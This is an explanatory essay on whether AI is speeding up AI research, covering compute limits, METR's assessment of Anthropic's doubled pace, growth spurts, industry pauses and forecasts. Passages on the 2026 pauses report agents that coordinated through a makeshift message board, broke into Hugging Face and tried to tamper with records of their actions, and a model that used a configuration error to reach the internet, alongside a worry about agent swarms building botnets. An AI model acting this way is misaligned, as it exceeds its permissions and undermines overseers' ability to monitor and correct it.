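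Choosing experiments better could also save compute. Jaffe and Sherburn required Claude Opus 5 to keep working while each experiment ran, until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It searched the literature much more widely, and they estimate that it used experimental compute 1.38 times as efficiently. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking might not have helped, and it raised the total cost by 53 per cent. AI labour also runs on chips, so a laboratory that is short of them has to decide how many to use for thinking rather than experiments.

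*ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on real AI research problems, suggests that the agents of early 2026 would have gained more from better judgement about how to use compute than from more of it. Their results typically stopped improving after about nine hours, and additional compute then went disproportionately to retries, debugging and experiments much like earlier ones. Agents that took more actions for each token they wrote also tended to do worse (correlation −0.47). This may change as models improve.

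More efficient software is the most promising way around the shortage of computing power. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given size. Doubling both inputs doubles research output in the production function, whatever the elasticity. Some of these savings will run out soon. Cunningham and colleagues point out that code running at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency can get at most twice as fast. But some algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may have much further to go.

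Better algorithms do not relieve the shortage of computing power if experiments have to keep up with the frontier. Whitfill and Wu note that such algorithms help the experiments and the final training run equally. If a laboratory used a twofold algorithmic gain to train a better model on the same chips, improving on that model would take experiments that use as much computing power as before, so the laboratory could still run only nine experiments.

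Some kinds of research probably need more computing power than others. A million AI researchers with few chips could make rapid progress on faster code, better training settings and other changes whose effects show up in small models. They would find it much harder to choose a successor to the Transformer. Their progress might still be substantial, but Gundlach and colleagues' figures suggest that it would not include the kind of discovery behind most of the past gains.

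### A trial that could settle it

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill, proposes giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each one innovates. Random assignment would avoid a problem with the historical data, in which laboratories with more compute also tend to have more and better-paid staff. Ho and Whitfill also want to test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. They concede that a test at frontier scale would require a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford.

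As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a trial that assigns compute budgets at random. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of model sizes partly addresses the question of scale, and Jaffe and Sherburn's test of extra thinking resembles a small trial in which labour rises while experimental hardware stays fixed. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories randomise both labour and compute across teams. They expect this to be expensive and propose replacing people with AI agents to cut the cost.

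Agents would also make possible the large changes in labour that a trial needs to measure the elasticity. With equal weights and fixed compute, doubling labour raises output by 46 per cent if the elasticity is 2 and by 33 per cent if it is 0.5. Research output is so hard to measure that a trial could easily miss this difference. A hundredfold increase in labour would raise output 30-fold in the first case and twofold in the second, which would be hard to miss. A laboratory could run a hundred agents instead of one, but it could not give a team a hundred times as many human researchers for a month.

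If those hundred agents produced a disappointing result, they might be short of compute, or they might all be pursuing the same few ideas. To tell which, the trial would need a second group of a hundred agents with far more compute. If that group did much better, a shortage of compute was limiting the first.

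## Is AI already speeding up AI development?

Without such a trial, the best evidence comes from how quickly models have been improving. METR searched Anthropic's internal records for a change of pace and concluded in November 2026 that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The public evidence for the faster pace is fairly good, but the public evidence that AI caused it is much thinner because Anthropic redacted most of it.

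### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff carried out the assessment between 12 August and 29 October 2026, according to METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German. They had expected to find little acceleration, reasoning that research has diminishing returns and progress had depended on growing compute, so a clear acceleration would need remarkable growth in some other input. By the end, most of the team believed in a doubling, though they still disagreed.

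Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of its algorithmic efficiency, figures for training compute and agent spending, and records of which staff had contributed to which advances. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, covering a range of topics but not the most sensitive ones. It met frequently with two Anthropic researchers who it believes know more than anyone about measuring AI's effect on the company's research. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic withheld information altogether in a few cases.

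METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies let it use their models for free (KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). Anthropic could redact anything non-public in METR's text of roughly 100 pages. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether they relied on redacted material, and they did. METR also admitted that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible readings, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to fit it together (uncutnews.ch). Even a reader with the full text might therefore be unsure.

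### A doubling on Anthropic's index

Most of the evidence that METR could publish comes from the AECI, Anthropic's capability index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The company had made about as much progress in a year as in the previous two years.

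METR's overall judgement is less precise, and it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. A confidence interval mainly reflects how far the scores scatter around the fitted lines, so METR presumably widened the range to allow for doubts about the index itself.

The result doesn't seem to depend on one choice of method. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast transcript, Rodriguez says that METR tried other statistical techniques, changed the benchmarks and left out certain models, and that almost every version gave roughly a doubling.

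Toby Ord finds from the same scores that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. He allows for the fact that Mythos came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors, since bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. For example, suppose the index had been rising by 10 points a year and then rose by 19 in a year. If 5 of those points came from a one-off jump, the underlying rate is 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old one.

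Later models help to distinguish a one-off jump from a faster climb. After a one-off jump, scores would rise at the old rate again, and the average rate since October 2025 would fall as new models arrived. Instead, the estimated speed-up has increased. Anthropic had put it at 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, its published document on that model's testing. METR said its own figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, Infobae reports. The newest three, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

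So Mythos alone probably can't explain the faster pace. If the newer models had jumps of their own, a company that produces a jump every few months is still progressing faster in the ordinary sense. Progress has sped up even by Ord's figure.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies to Ord differently. He points out that the test scores were only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic didn't redact, not the main reason for its conclusion. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. That should carry some weight, since METR began with the opposite expectation, but outsiders can't check how much it deserves.

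### Why METR credits AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was using more compute, but its use had also been growing each year before October 2025. If training compute tripled every year, it would add about the same number of points to the index each year, which could explain why scores kept rising but not why they began to rise faster. Even if compute were the only source of progress, its growth would have had to increase from threefold to about ninefold a year to double the pace. METR had Anthropic's training compute figures, so it could check for such an increase.

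This finding doesn't cover the chips that Anthropic uses for experiments. If experimental compute had begun to grow faster, researchers could have tested more ideas without help from AI. METR looked at experimental compute as a possible bottleneck, but Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't tell how much experimental compute contributed to the acceleration.

METR's best guess is that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. If Anthropic was moving at 1.9 times its old pace, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and everything else for about 0.2. METR is very uncertain about the 80 per cent, and most of the reasoning behind it is redacted.

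Rodriguez describes the reasons that remain public. Several researchers told METR that AI had greatly sped up work in their areas. One said colleagues could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". The scores also began to climb faster around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. A burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR doubts any of them could have sustained it for a year.

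Anthropic's own explanation is a problem for the argument from timing, though. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the leap in capability that came with Mythos Preview, quotes the company as saying that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". The people involved told Anthropic in interviews that the models available at the time, from an earlier and weaker generation, had not helped them significantly.

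If that is right, AI was not the main cause of one of the largest steps in the first half of the period. This is consistent with METR's account, in which other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and AI's contribution grew over time. But AI would then have had to become the main cause just as the human breakthroughs were running out, without a noticeable drop in pace. That could have happened, since the models were improving quickly, but it is a more complicated explanation than the timing first suggests.

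Estimates of uplift provide a rough check on METR's 80 per cent. If other causes had raised the pace of progress to 1.2 times the old one and AI raised it further to 1.9 times, AI multiplied it by about 1.6. Greenblatt estimated in April that quadrupling researcher labour would make progress 1.75 times as fast. On the same curve, making progress 1.6 times as fast would take an uplift of a little over three. Kwa argued that coding agents alone gave Anthropic's researchers an uplift of more than two in the second quarter. So METR's figure is believable if AI helped researchers more in October than in the spring, or helped with much besides coding.

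### No bottleneck in sight

METR also saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would prevent further progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. Its understanding of these limits changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and it says it is not confident in this conclusion.

The finding covers one company over one year, so it is weak evidence against a stall later in the decade. It is somewhat better evidence that a lack of experimental compute was not yet severely slowing AI researchers in late 2026, because a team with access to Anthropic's records should have had a fair chance of noticing such a slowdown.

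Because no bottlenecks are visible, METR sees a significant risk that further progress will accelerate research even more. Rodriguez says METR can't rule out a much faster pace within six months. She imagines two years of progress taking one year, then six months, then three months and then six weeks.

One doubling doesn't establish a series like that, because Anthropic could have doubled its pace even with feedback below the 15 per cent threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

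### What the index can miss

METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's warning that progress on "messy" tasks may not have sped up as much. Coding agents probably help most with research that has a clear score, so the index may be measuring progress where AI is most useful.

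The comparison also depends on whether the earlier rate was typical. In the illustration with 10 and 19 points, if Anthropic's old rate had been unusually low and 13 points a year were closer to normal, 19 points would be only about 1.5 times the normal rate. METR lists a low early rate among the reasons its estimate may be too high.

This possibility is worth taking seriously because Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when compared with other companies' models instead of its own past. Rodriguez relays METR's suggestions that Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or that its models may have been less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. A company catching up can adopt methods that others have already shown to work, which is easier than finding new ones and needs no help from AI.

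The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to test these explanations with public data. He expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it. This gives the result some support, but public data can't include the unreleased models that raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9.

The index may also miss some of the acceleration. METR found that growth in the AECI had at times understated growth in the models' real-world effects. For example, the growth in AI systems' scores on mathematics tests hadn't sped up much, even though the systems were beginning to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. A test made of problems with known answers gives no credit for solving open ones, and a model that already gets most of the questions right has little room to raise its score.

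### Anthropic's shifting estimates

Anthropic's policy on dangerous capabilities sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one, which is almost exactly the speed METR measured. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development much more closely. A small difference in the estimated speedup can therefore determine whether Anthropic needs these costly safeguards.

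| Published estimate | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's risk report, August 2026 | Less than 2× |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | At least 1.5× |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7× |
| METR's assessment, November 2026 | 1.9× |

The August report said progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2", and Anthropic did not think it had reached the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. The published statement was therefore true, but by only 0.03, and nobody can measure the speedup that precisely. Readers of the public version could not have known how close the figure was to 2.

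METR reviewed the public and private versions of that report together with other internal data. According to KSL, it concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR published this review on 5 November, the same day as its main assessment. In May, METR had found that an earlier edition, Anthropic's February report, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the argument left out the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

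These reviews make it harder to dismiss the acceleration as marketing, because a company that wanted to impress investors with self-improving AI would have had little reason to publish a figure that was too low. But Anthropic did have a reason to stay below its threshold, since crossing it brings obligations.

Anthropic has since said that it crossed the threshold. Rodriguez reports that in its stock-market filing, the company based this on the current pace of progress and on what it expects from its next models. It said there only that it was evaluating the implications. On 5 November, McCandlish promised that in the coming weeks the company would publish its own analysis of its speed, along with new steps on safety and security (ETV Bharat).

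### Why the public trend looks steadier

Epoch AI's public index shows no doubling in the pace of AI progress since October 2025. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score from any company had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later, a rate of about 16 points a year. If the industry had doubled its pace, the rate should have been closer to 28 points a year.

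Progress had sped up earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves, including a straight line and one that keeps getting steeper, to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Another Epoch AI analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found that the best ECI score had grown about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before.

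That was also nearly a doubling, and it came from a new kind of model at a time when AI agents did very little research. A change of pace on a capability index is therefore not enough to establish its cause. METR needs the interviews and the redacted material to connect Anthropic's doubling with AI.

In September 2026, Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the rate of progress had not kept climbing. METR's figure of 1.9 doesn't rule this out. It compares one period with another, so it would fit a single step up to a faster, steady pace just as well as a pace that rises every month. METR also mentions signs that some growth rates had recently increased again, which would count against Naam if they hold up. But the evidence for a step up is much stronger than the evidence for a continuing climb.

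Unreleased models can also make the public trend look slower than the internal one. Suppose a company's best internal model had been gaining 10 points a year until October 2025, and then gained 20 over the next year. If the company always released models two months after finishing them, the public would see a gain of about 18 points that year. If the delay grew from two months to six, the public would see a gain of only about 12 points, which would hide nearly all of the acceleration.

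Something like this may have happened at Anthropic. Model 2 finished training in July and was still unreleased when METR completed its work at the end of October. Mowshowitz says the internal models rule out the view that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace, which one could still argue from public models alone. However, outsiders can't test the internal models and have to trust Anthropic's scores for them.

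A record for the whole industry can hide a change at one company, even without release delays. Suppose the best rival model gains 14 points a year and Anthropic starts 6 points behind. If Anthropic doubles its pace from 10 points a year to 20, it will take a year to catch up, and until then the public record keeps rising by 14 points a year.

Revenue can make AI seem to be accelerating even when no company's growth has sped up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic made up a growing share of it.

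### Looking for faster discoveries

Researchers can avoid some of the problems with benchmarks by counting discoveries instead. In an August 2026 note for METR, *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, Cunningham and Rush used public time series from cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to examine whether language models had raised the rate of discovery.

Progress in each of the three fields would be evidence of something different about AI development. Mythos Preview found thousands of software vulnerabilities, which could make a count of security discoveries rise sharply within weeks. That rise would show what a finished model can do when people use it to search old code, but very little about how soon the next model will arrive. A run of new theorems would be better evidence of research ability, though still not of faster AI research.

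Algorithmic progress is the closest to what METR was trying to measure at Anthropic. In April, METR had classified the human and agent contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Unlike with the AECI, observers can see who or what produced each improvement instead of inferring it from the timing. However, the models are tiny, and the methods that gave the largest historical gains needed scale.

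Public counts also omit discoveries that laboratories keep secret. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because it might help competitors, so the discoveries that matter most for the pace of frontier AI are probably the least likely to be counted. If public algorithmic discoveries had not sped up, that would be only weak evidence that private ones hadn't.

### What this means for the three scenarios

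METR's findings make it unlikely that a stall had begun at Anthropic by October 2026. Even at the low end of METR's range, the company's models were improving 1.3 times as fast as before. The findings don't rule out a later stall. They also provide little evidence about research taste, because well-specified tasks hardly test it.

The division of labour at Anthropic matches the compounding gains scenario, since people remained in control and used AI mainly as an assistant. It is less clear whether the gains were compounding, because a year of data is too little to distinguish a one-time increase in pace from one that will continue.

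Full recursive self-improvement had not arrived. "We are not there yet", Anthropic wrote in June, and METR's findings in November imply the same. The doubling is a weak guide to how close it was, because a laboratory could double its speed while people still made every important decision. The early signs of autonomous research would be a better guide, but Anthropic has published very little about them.

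## Sequences, mixtures and outcomes outside the three scenarios

Favaro and Clark write of "at least three" futures, and say the outcome depends both on whether the trend continues and on what people choose to do if it does. So they don't claim that their list is complete. The scenarios can also overlap. A stall is about how fast capabilities improve, while compounding gains and full recursive self-improvement differ mainly in who directs the research. Treating these as separate questions gives four possibilities:

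| | Capabilities improve quickly | Capabilities barely improve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People direct the research | Compounding gains | Stall |
| AI systems direct the research | Full recursive self-improvement | No name in Anthropic's essay |

In the unnamed case, AI systems do all of a laboratory's research but find almost nothing, which would be both full recursive self-improvement and a stall. The table also simplifies the case in which people direct fast progress. Before 2025, models improved quickly even though AI did very little of the work, and they could keep improving if AI's help levelled off but laboratories kept buying chips.

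### One scenario after another

A laboratory could also pass through several scenarios in turn. People might direct the research for a few years while AI did more and more of it. AI might then take over the remaining decisions and greatly speed up progress for some months, until the improvements it was good at finding ran out. Chan and colleagues expect an acceleration to last only as long as the return to research stays above 1.

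Cunningham and colleagues give a reason to expect temporary accelerations, which they call growth spurts. AI will very likely be better at improving some parts of model training than others, and the other parts will then limit further progress.

Suppose developing a model requires two processes, each costing 50 units of computing. AI keeps improving the second process, and nobody improves the first. Cost is the inverse of efficiency, so overall efficiency *A* follows from the efficiencies of the two processes:

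1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

| Gain in the process that AI improves | Cost of that process | Total cost | Overall gain in efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50 | 100 | 1× |
| 2× | 25 | 75 | 1.33× |
| 10× | 5 | 55 | 1.82× |
| 100× | 0.5 | 50.5 | 1.98× |
| The process becomes free | 0 | 50 | 2× |

Even if AI reduces its process to zero units, overall efficiency only doubles. The arithmetic is the same as in Amdahl's law, but here it limits what the research can achieve as well as how quickly it goes. A laboratory held back by slow human review gets its discoveries eventually, but waiting doesn't help in this example because no discovery about the second process can save more than the 50 units it originally used.

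The feedback loop weakens as well. At first the second process makes up half the cost, so improving it by 1 per cent raises overall efficiency by about half a per cent. Once it is ten times as efficient, it makes up only 9 per cent of the cost, and the same improvement adds about 0.09 per cent. The loop would then be less than a fifth as strong as at the start. A laboratory could therefore begin well above the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration and fall below it during a single spurt.

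A stall would not necessarily follow. If people were doubling the efficiency of the first process every year, overall efficiency would also come to double every year once the second process required almost no resources. If AI learned to improve the first process, another spurt would begin. A series of spurts might be hard to distinguish from steady compounding in yearly figures.

A spurt can also end because a process reaches a natural limit. If a program runs at 50 per cent of its maximum speed, a job that takes 100 hours could take 50 at best. Getting the program to 90 per cent would cut the job to about 56 hours, and further work could save at most six more. If running that program were half of a laboratory's costs, going from 50 per cent to the maximum would raise overall efficiency by only a third. The maximum applies to one algorithm on one kind of chip, though, so a better algorithm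 or a new chip could raise it.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as running a finished model more efficiently, and less with choosing an architecture, where checking takes a lot of resources. The evidence so far fits this. Claude's largest gains at Anthropic came in a test of speeding up training code, where a timer and correctness checks can score the result.

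The doubling in Anthropic's pace that METR found could also be a growth spurt. To tell whether it was, outsiders would need to know which parts of model development had improved most, and Anthropic hasn't published that.

### Fast inside the laboratory, slow outside

In a growth spurt, there is a limit to how far AI can improve its own development. Progress might also accelerate with no apparent limit and still have little effect on most of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. AI needs only the narrow capabilities to speed up its own development. Models could quickly get better at code and mathematics, and therefore at building their successors, without getting much better at handling a difficult client or managing a building site.

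Whether broad abilities keep up depends on how much they gain from each improvement in algorithms. Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles after 12 months, again after six more, and again after three. The effect on some measure of broad ability could be very different in each of these cases:

| Points of broad ability gained at each doubling | Points gained per month | Broad progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
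| 10, 10, 10 | 0.83, 1.67, 3.33 | Accelerates |
| 10, 5, 2.5 | 0.83, 0.83, 0.83 | Steady |
| 10, 4, 1.6 | 0.83, 0.67, 0.53 | Slows down |

In the last row, algorithms are improving four times as fast by the end, but broad progress has slowed by more than a third.

Training data are the most likely cause of such a gap. Models can learn mathematics and coding from automatic checks, but Chan and colleagues point out that progress in a field like biology might have to rely on slower, noisier and more expensive feedback from the real world. They also expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. People can write demonstrations to make up some of the shortfall, but they may struggle to demonstrate skills that exceed their own.

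Staff and customers of a laboratory in this position could give different but accurate accounts of the same model. Staff might see each model designing and training its successor without researchers, which is full recursive self-improvement. Customers might see existing systems spread through the economy while new ones added little, which matches the description of a stall in Anthropic's essay.

Some evidence seems to show this already. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years, and on average the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. But most of the period covered came before agents could work unsupervised for hours, and firms can be slow to adopt useful tools. Anthropic's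 revenue also jumped in 2026, which suggests that customers were finding new models very useful, though many of them were buying help with code.

METR's warning that progress on messy tasks may not have doubled is more relevant. If someone confirmed it by testing the same models on messy and well-specified tasks, that would be good evidence of a narrow acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow capabilities than in broad ones, at least in the near term. But the line between the two isn't sharp. A system optimized only to raise its benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps updating itself while people use it. Narrow progress could then quickly become broad, and people watching economic statistics would have little warning.

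A narrow acceleration would give society more time in some ways, as Chan and colleagues point out, but it could still be dangerous. Breaking into computers has clear signs of success, so AI agents could become good at it without becoming good at running a business. In September 2026, Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a misaligned swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked machines.

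### Slowing down on purpose

Laboratories could also choose not to go faster, whereas in a stall they are unable to. Favaro and Clark wrote in June that they would expect Anthropic to slow down or stop temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and there were systems to verify a pause.

A coordinated pause would require several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop on the same terms and be able to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. A training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and a laboratory that cheated could take the lead. Favaro and Clark mention that verification regimes for other technologies took decades to build. A single laboratory could pause immediately, but they think this would mainly change which laboratory was ahead.

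Every pause in 2026 was a single company's decision about its own work. The first pauses followed an incident in July, when OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents a set of hacking tests to complete separately. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

In August, OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its later account in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. OpenAI set teams of agents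 to look for ways out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Neither company seems to have published an estimate of how much progress it lost. If OpenAI had made no progress during its two-week and 11-day pauses, it would have lost 25 days, or about 7 per cent of a year. The real loss may have been smaller, because people could still plan experiments and fix code, but the delay to the largest run could have added to it. Any slowdown at Anthropic was too small to undo the doubling that METR found, since METR's assessment ran until late October.

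Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* appeared during those weeks, on 12 September. He asked companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and the United States to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. He wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders to confirm that they had, but he did not ask anyone to halt training.

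He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study. Current models do show them. He argued that gaining even a year or two could let researchers greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. That depends on how they use the time, because a delay alone does not improve safety.

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, all expressed support. Many staff at frontier laboratories did too. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* counts 1,224 of their signatures on a letter about being able to pace AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

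The support had little visible effect on the pace of development that autumn. Anthropic and its competitors went on announcing more powerful models (Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*). Musk himself thought that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Withholding them would slow progress only for customers. Even if the withheld models were good at everything, the gap between laboratories and the outside world would be much the same as in a narrow acceleration.

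On 30 November, Anthropic introduced its 14-day wait and postponed initial training of its next model from November until at least January. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, adds that more than 100 people were moving from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, joining dozens who had already moved. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei describes these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, but the wait could grow over time (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026)).

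It is too early to measure the effect of these steps. In the earlier sketch of a 19-week generation, a six-week delay would make one generation about a third longer. Anthropic might recover some of that time, since researchers could use the delay to find better methods for the run. The pause in releases shouldn't slow internal research much, although it could reduce the revenue that pays for chips. Even so, six weeks is a significant loss when, by Amodei's account, American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

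A longer slowdown would need government support, and the two governments that matter most, those of the United States and China, were hostile or suspicious. President Trump rejected the idea in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance (Alberto). Parekh reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, also disagreed with the idea. According to Punto Informatico, a law may have better prospects in the new Congress, which has a Democratic majority, but Trump could veto it.

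Other critics want much more than pacing. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that some AI safety experts believe Amodei's proposed law would fail to prevent the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. If such a ban were adopted worldwide and held, AI development would fall outside all three scenarios, because capabilities would stop at a level people had chosen.

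Anthropic's position on a pause is somewhat unclear. In a June essay, it wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option. In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. The two statements are compatible, since the first concerned a pause that everyone could verify, and that option still did not exist in November. But "undesirable" is a stronger objection than "infeasible", and better verification might not remove it.

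A pause that stopped only the largest training runs might not have a lasting effect. Suppose chips and algorithms together normally increase effective compute 15-fold each year. If both kept improving during a one-year pause, the first run afterwards could use 15 times as much effective compute as it would have without the delay, and capabilities would return to the old trend in one jump. Society would gain a year to prepare but then face a larger shock than usual. If algorithmic progress depends on scale, as work by Gundlach and colleagues suggests, the jump would be smaller.

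People outside the industry can slow it down too. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion, which is small compared with annual investment approaching $1 trillion.

### Other ways to divide up the future

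The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international panel of experts, describes three plausible paths for AI progress up to 2030: it could slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. These outcomes differ only in speed, so they don't overlap as those in Anthropic's list do, but they leave out who directs the research. If AI systems did all the research but a limited supply of chips kept progress at its current rate, the outcome would count as continuity, even though people no longer had a role in the research.

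Parekh instead divides the future by who does the work. In his account, people first design and judge the experiments with AI's help, then AI does most of the work under supervision, and finally AI builds its successor alone. He places the industry in the middle stage. That placement matches the evidence from Anthropic reasonably well, but describing these as stages makes the last one sound inevitable and leaves no obvious place for a stall.

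Acceleration could also come in two phases, because advances in software and advances in hardware, which Chan and colleagues distinguish, could happen at different times. Software could improve in a burst and then run into diminishing returns, and people living through the slowdown might well call it a stall. If AI had meanwhile learned to design and make better chips, a second acceleration could follow years later, after companies had built the factories.

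A single detailed story can include such a sequence, which a list of separate scenarios tends to hide. *AI 2027*, co-written by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, takes this approach. He told Lawfare that it describes one possible future in about 50 pages, year by year and then month by month. But each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true as written.

The later *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes what governments should do. In it, countries coordinate internationally before the United States seriously regulates its own companies, but AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that domestic regulation may be a good place to start. The project defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a given level of capability appear within a particular jurisdiction. By that definition, the United States could successfully pace its own laboratories while full recursive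 self-improvement began in another country.

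## How researchers and forecasters weigh the three scenarios

Few forecasters have used Anthropic's three scenarios. Most give dates for other events, such as automated coding or general AI, and only some of those events fit a scenario. The main forecasts don't give a probability for a stall, and it can't be calculated by subtracting the probability of faster progress from 100 per cent. If someone gives a 60 per cent chance that AI will build its own successor by the end of 2028, the other 40 per cent includes a stall, many more years of compounding gains, and a successor that arrives in 2029.

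### What 25 researchers expected

For their 2025 interviews on automating AI research, Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed. Seven worked for frontier AI companies, four had left one, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people. This definition combines full recursive self-improvement with self-sustaining acceleration.

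Seventeen of the 25 described much the same path. AI would first make researchers faster, then carry out parts of the research under their direction, and finally run the whole research cycle. The first two stages are compounding gains and the last is full recursive self-improvement. Most of the 25 thought full recursive self-improvement was possible, and only two clearly rejected it, but 16 expressed technical doubts about explosive growth.

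Eleven named computing power as a possible limit, and five named data. Some of the eleven saw computing power as an engineering problem that more construction would solve, while others saw a physical barrier. Many also expected coming up with research ideas to be the harder part to automate. One company researcher considered human time a massive constraint but expected that constraint to disappear once models could evaluate their own answers.

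Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path through incremental improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. These obstacles could cause a stall, although people may see them without expecting them to last.

### METR's pilot study

In August 2025, METR (2025) published a small study with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, estimated the probability of a threefold acceleration, in which effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. The experts' median estimate was 20 per cent and the superforecasters' was 8 per cent.

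The two groups then answered again, assuming that AI had beaten human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects. Their median forecasts were 20.5 and 18 per cent, so both still thought a threefold acceleration unlikely. METR concludes that such a result would settle most of the disagreement between the groups. The test by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents wrote two papers that the graders rejected, suggests that AI had not reached that level by mid-2026.

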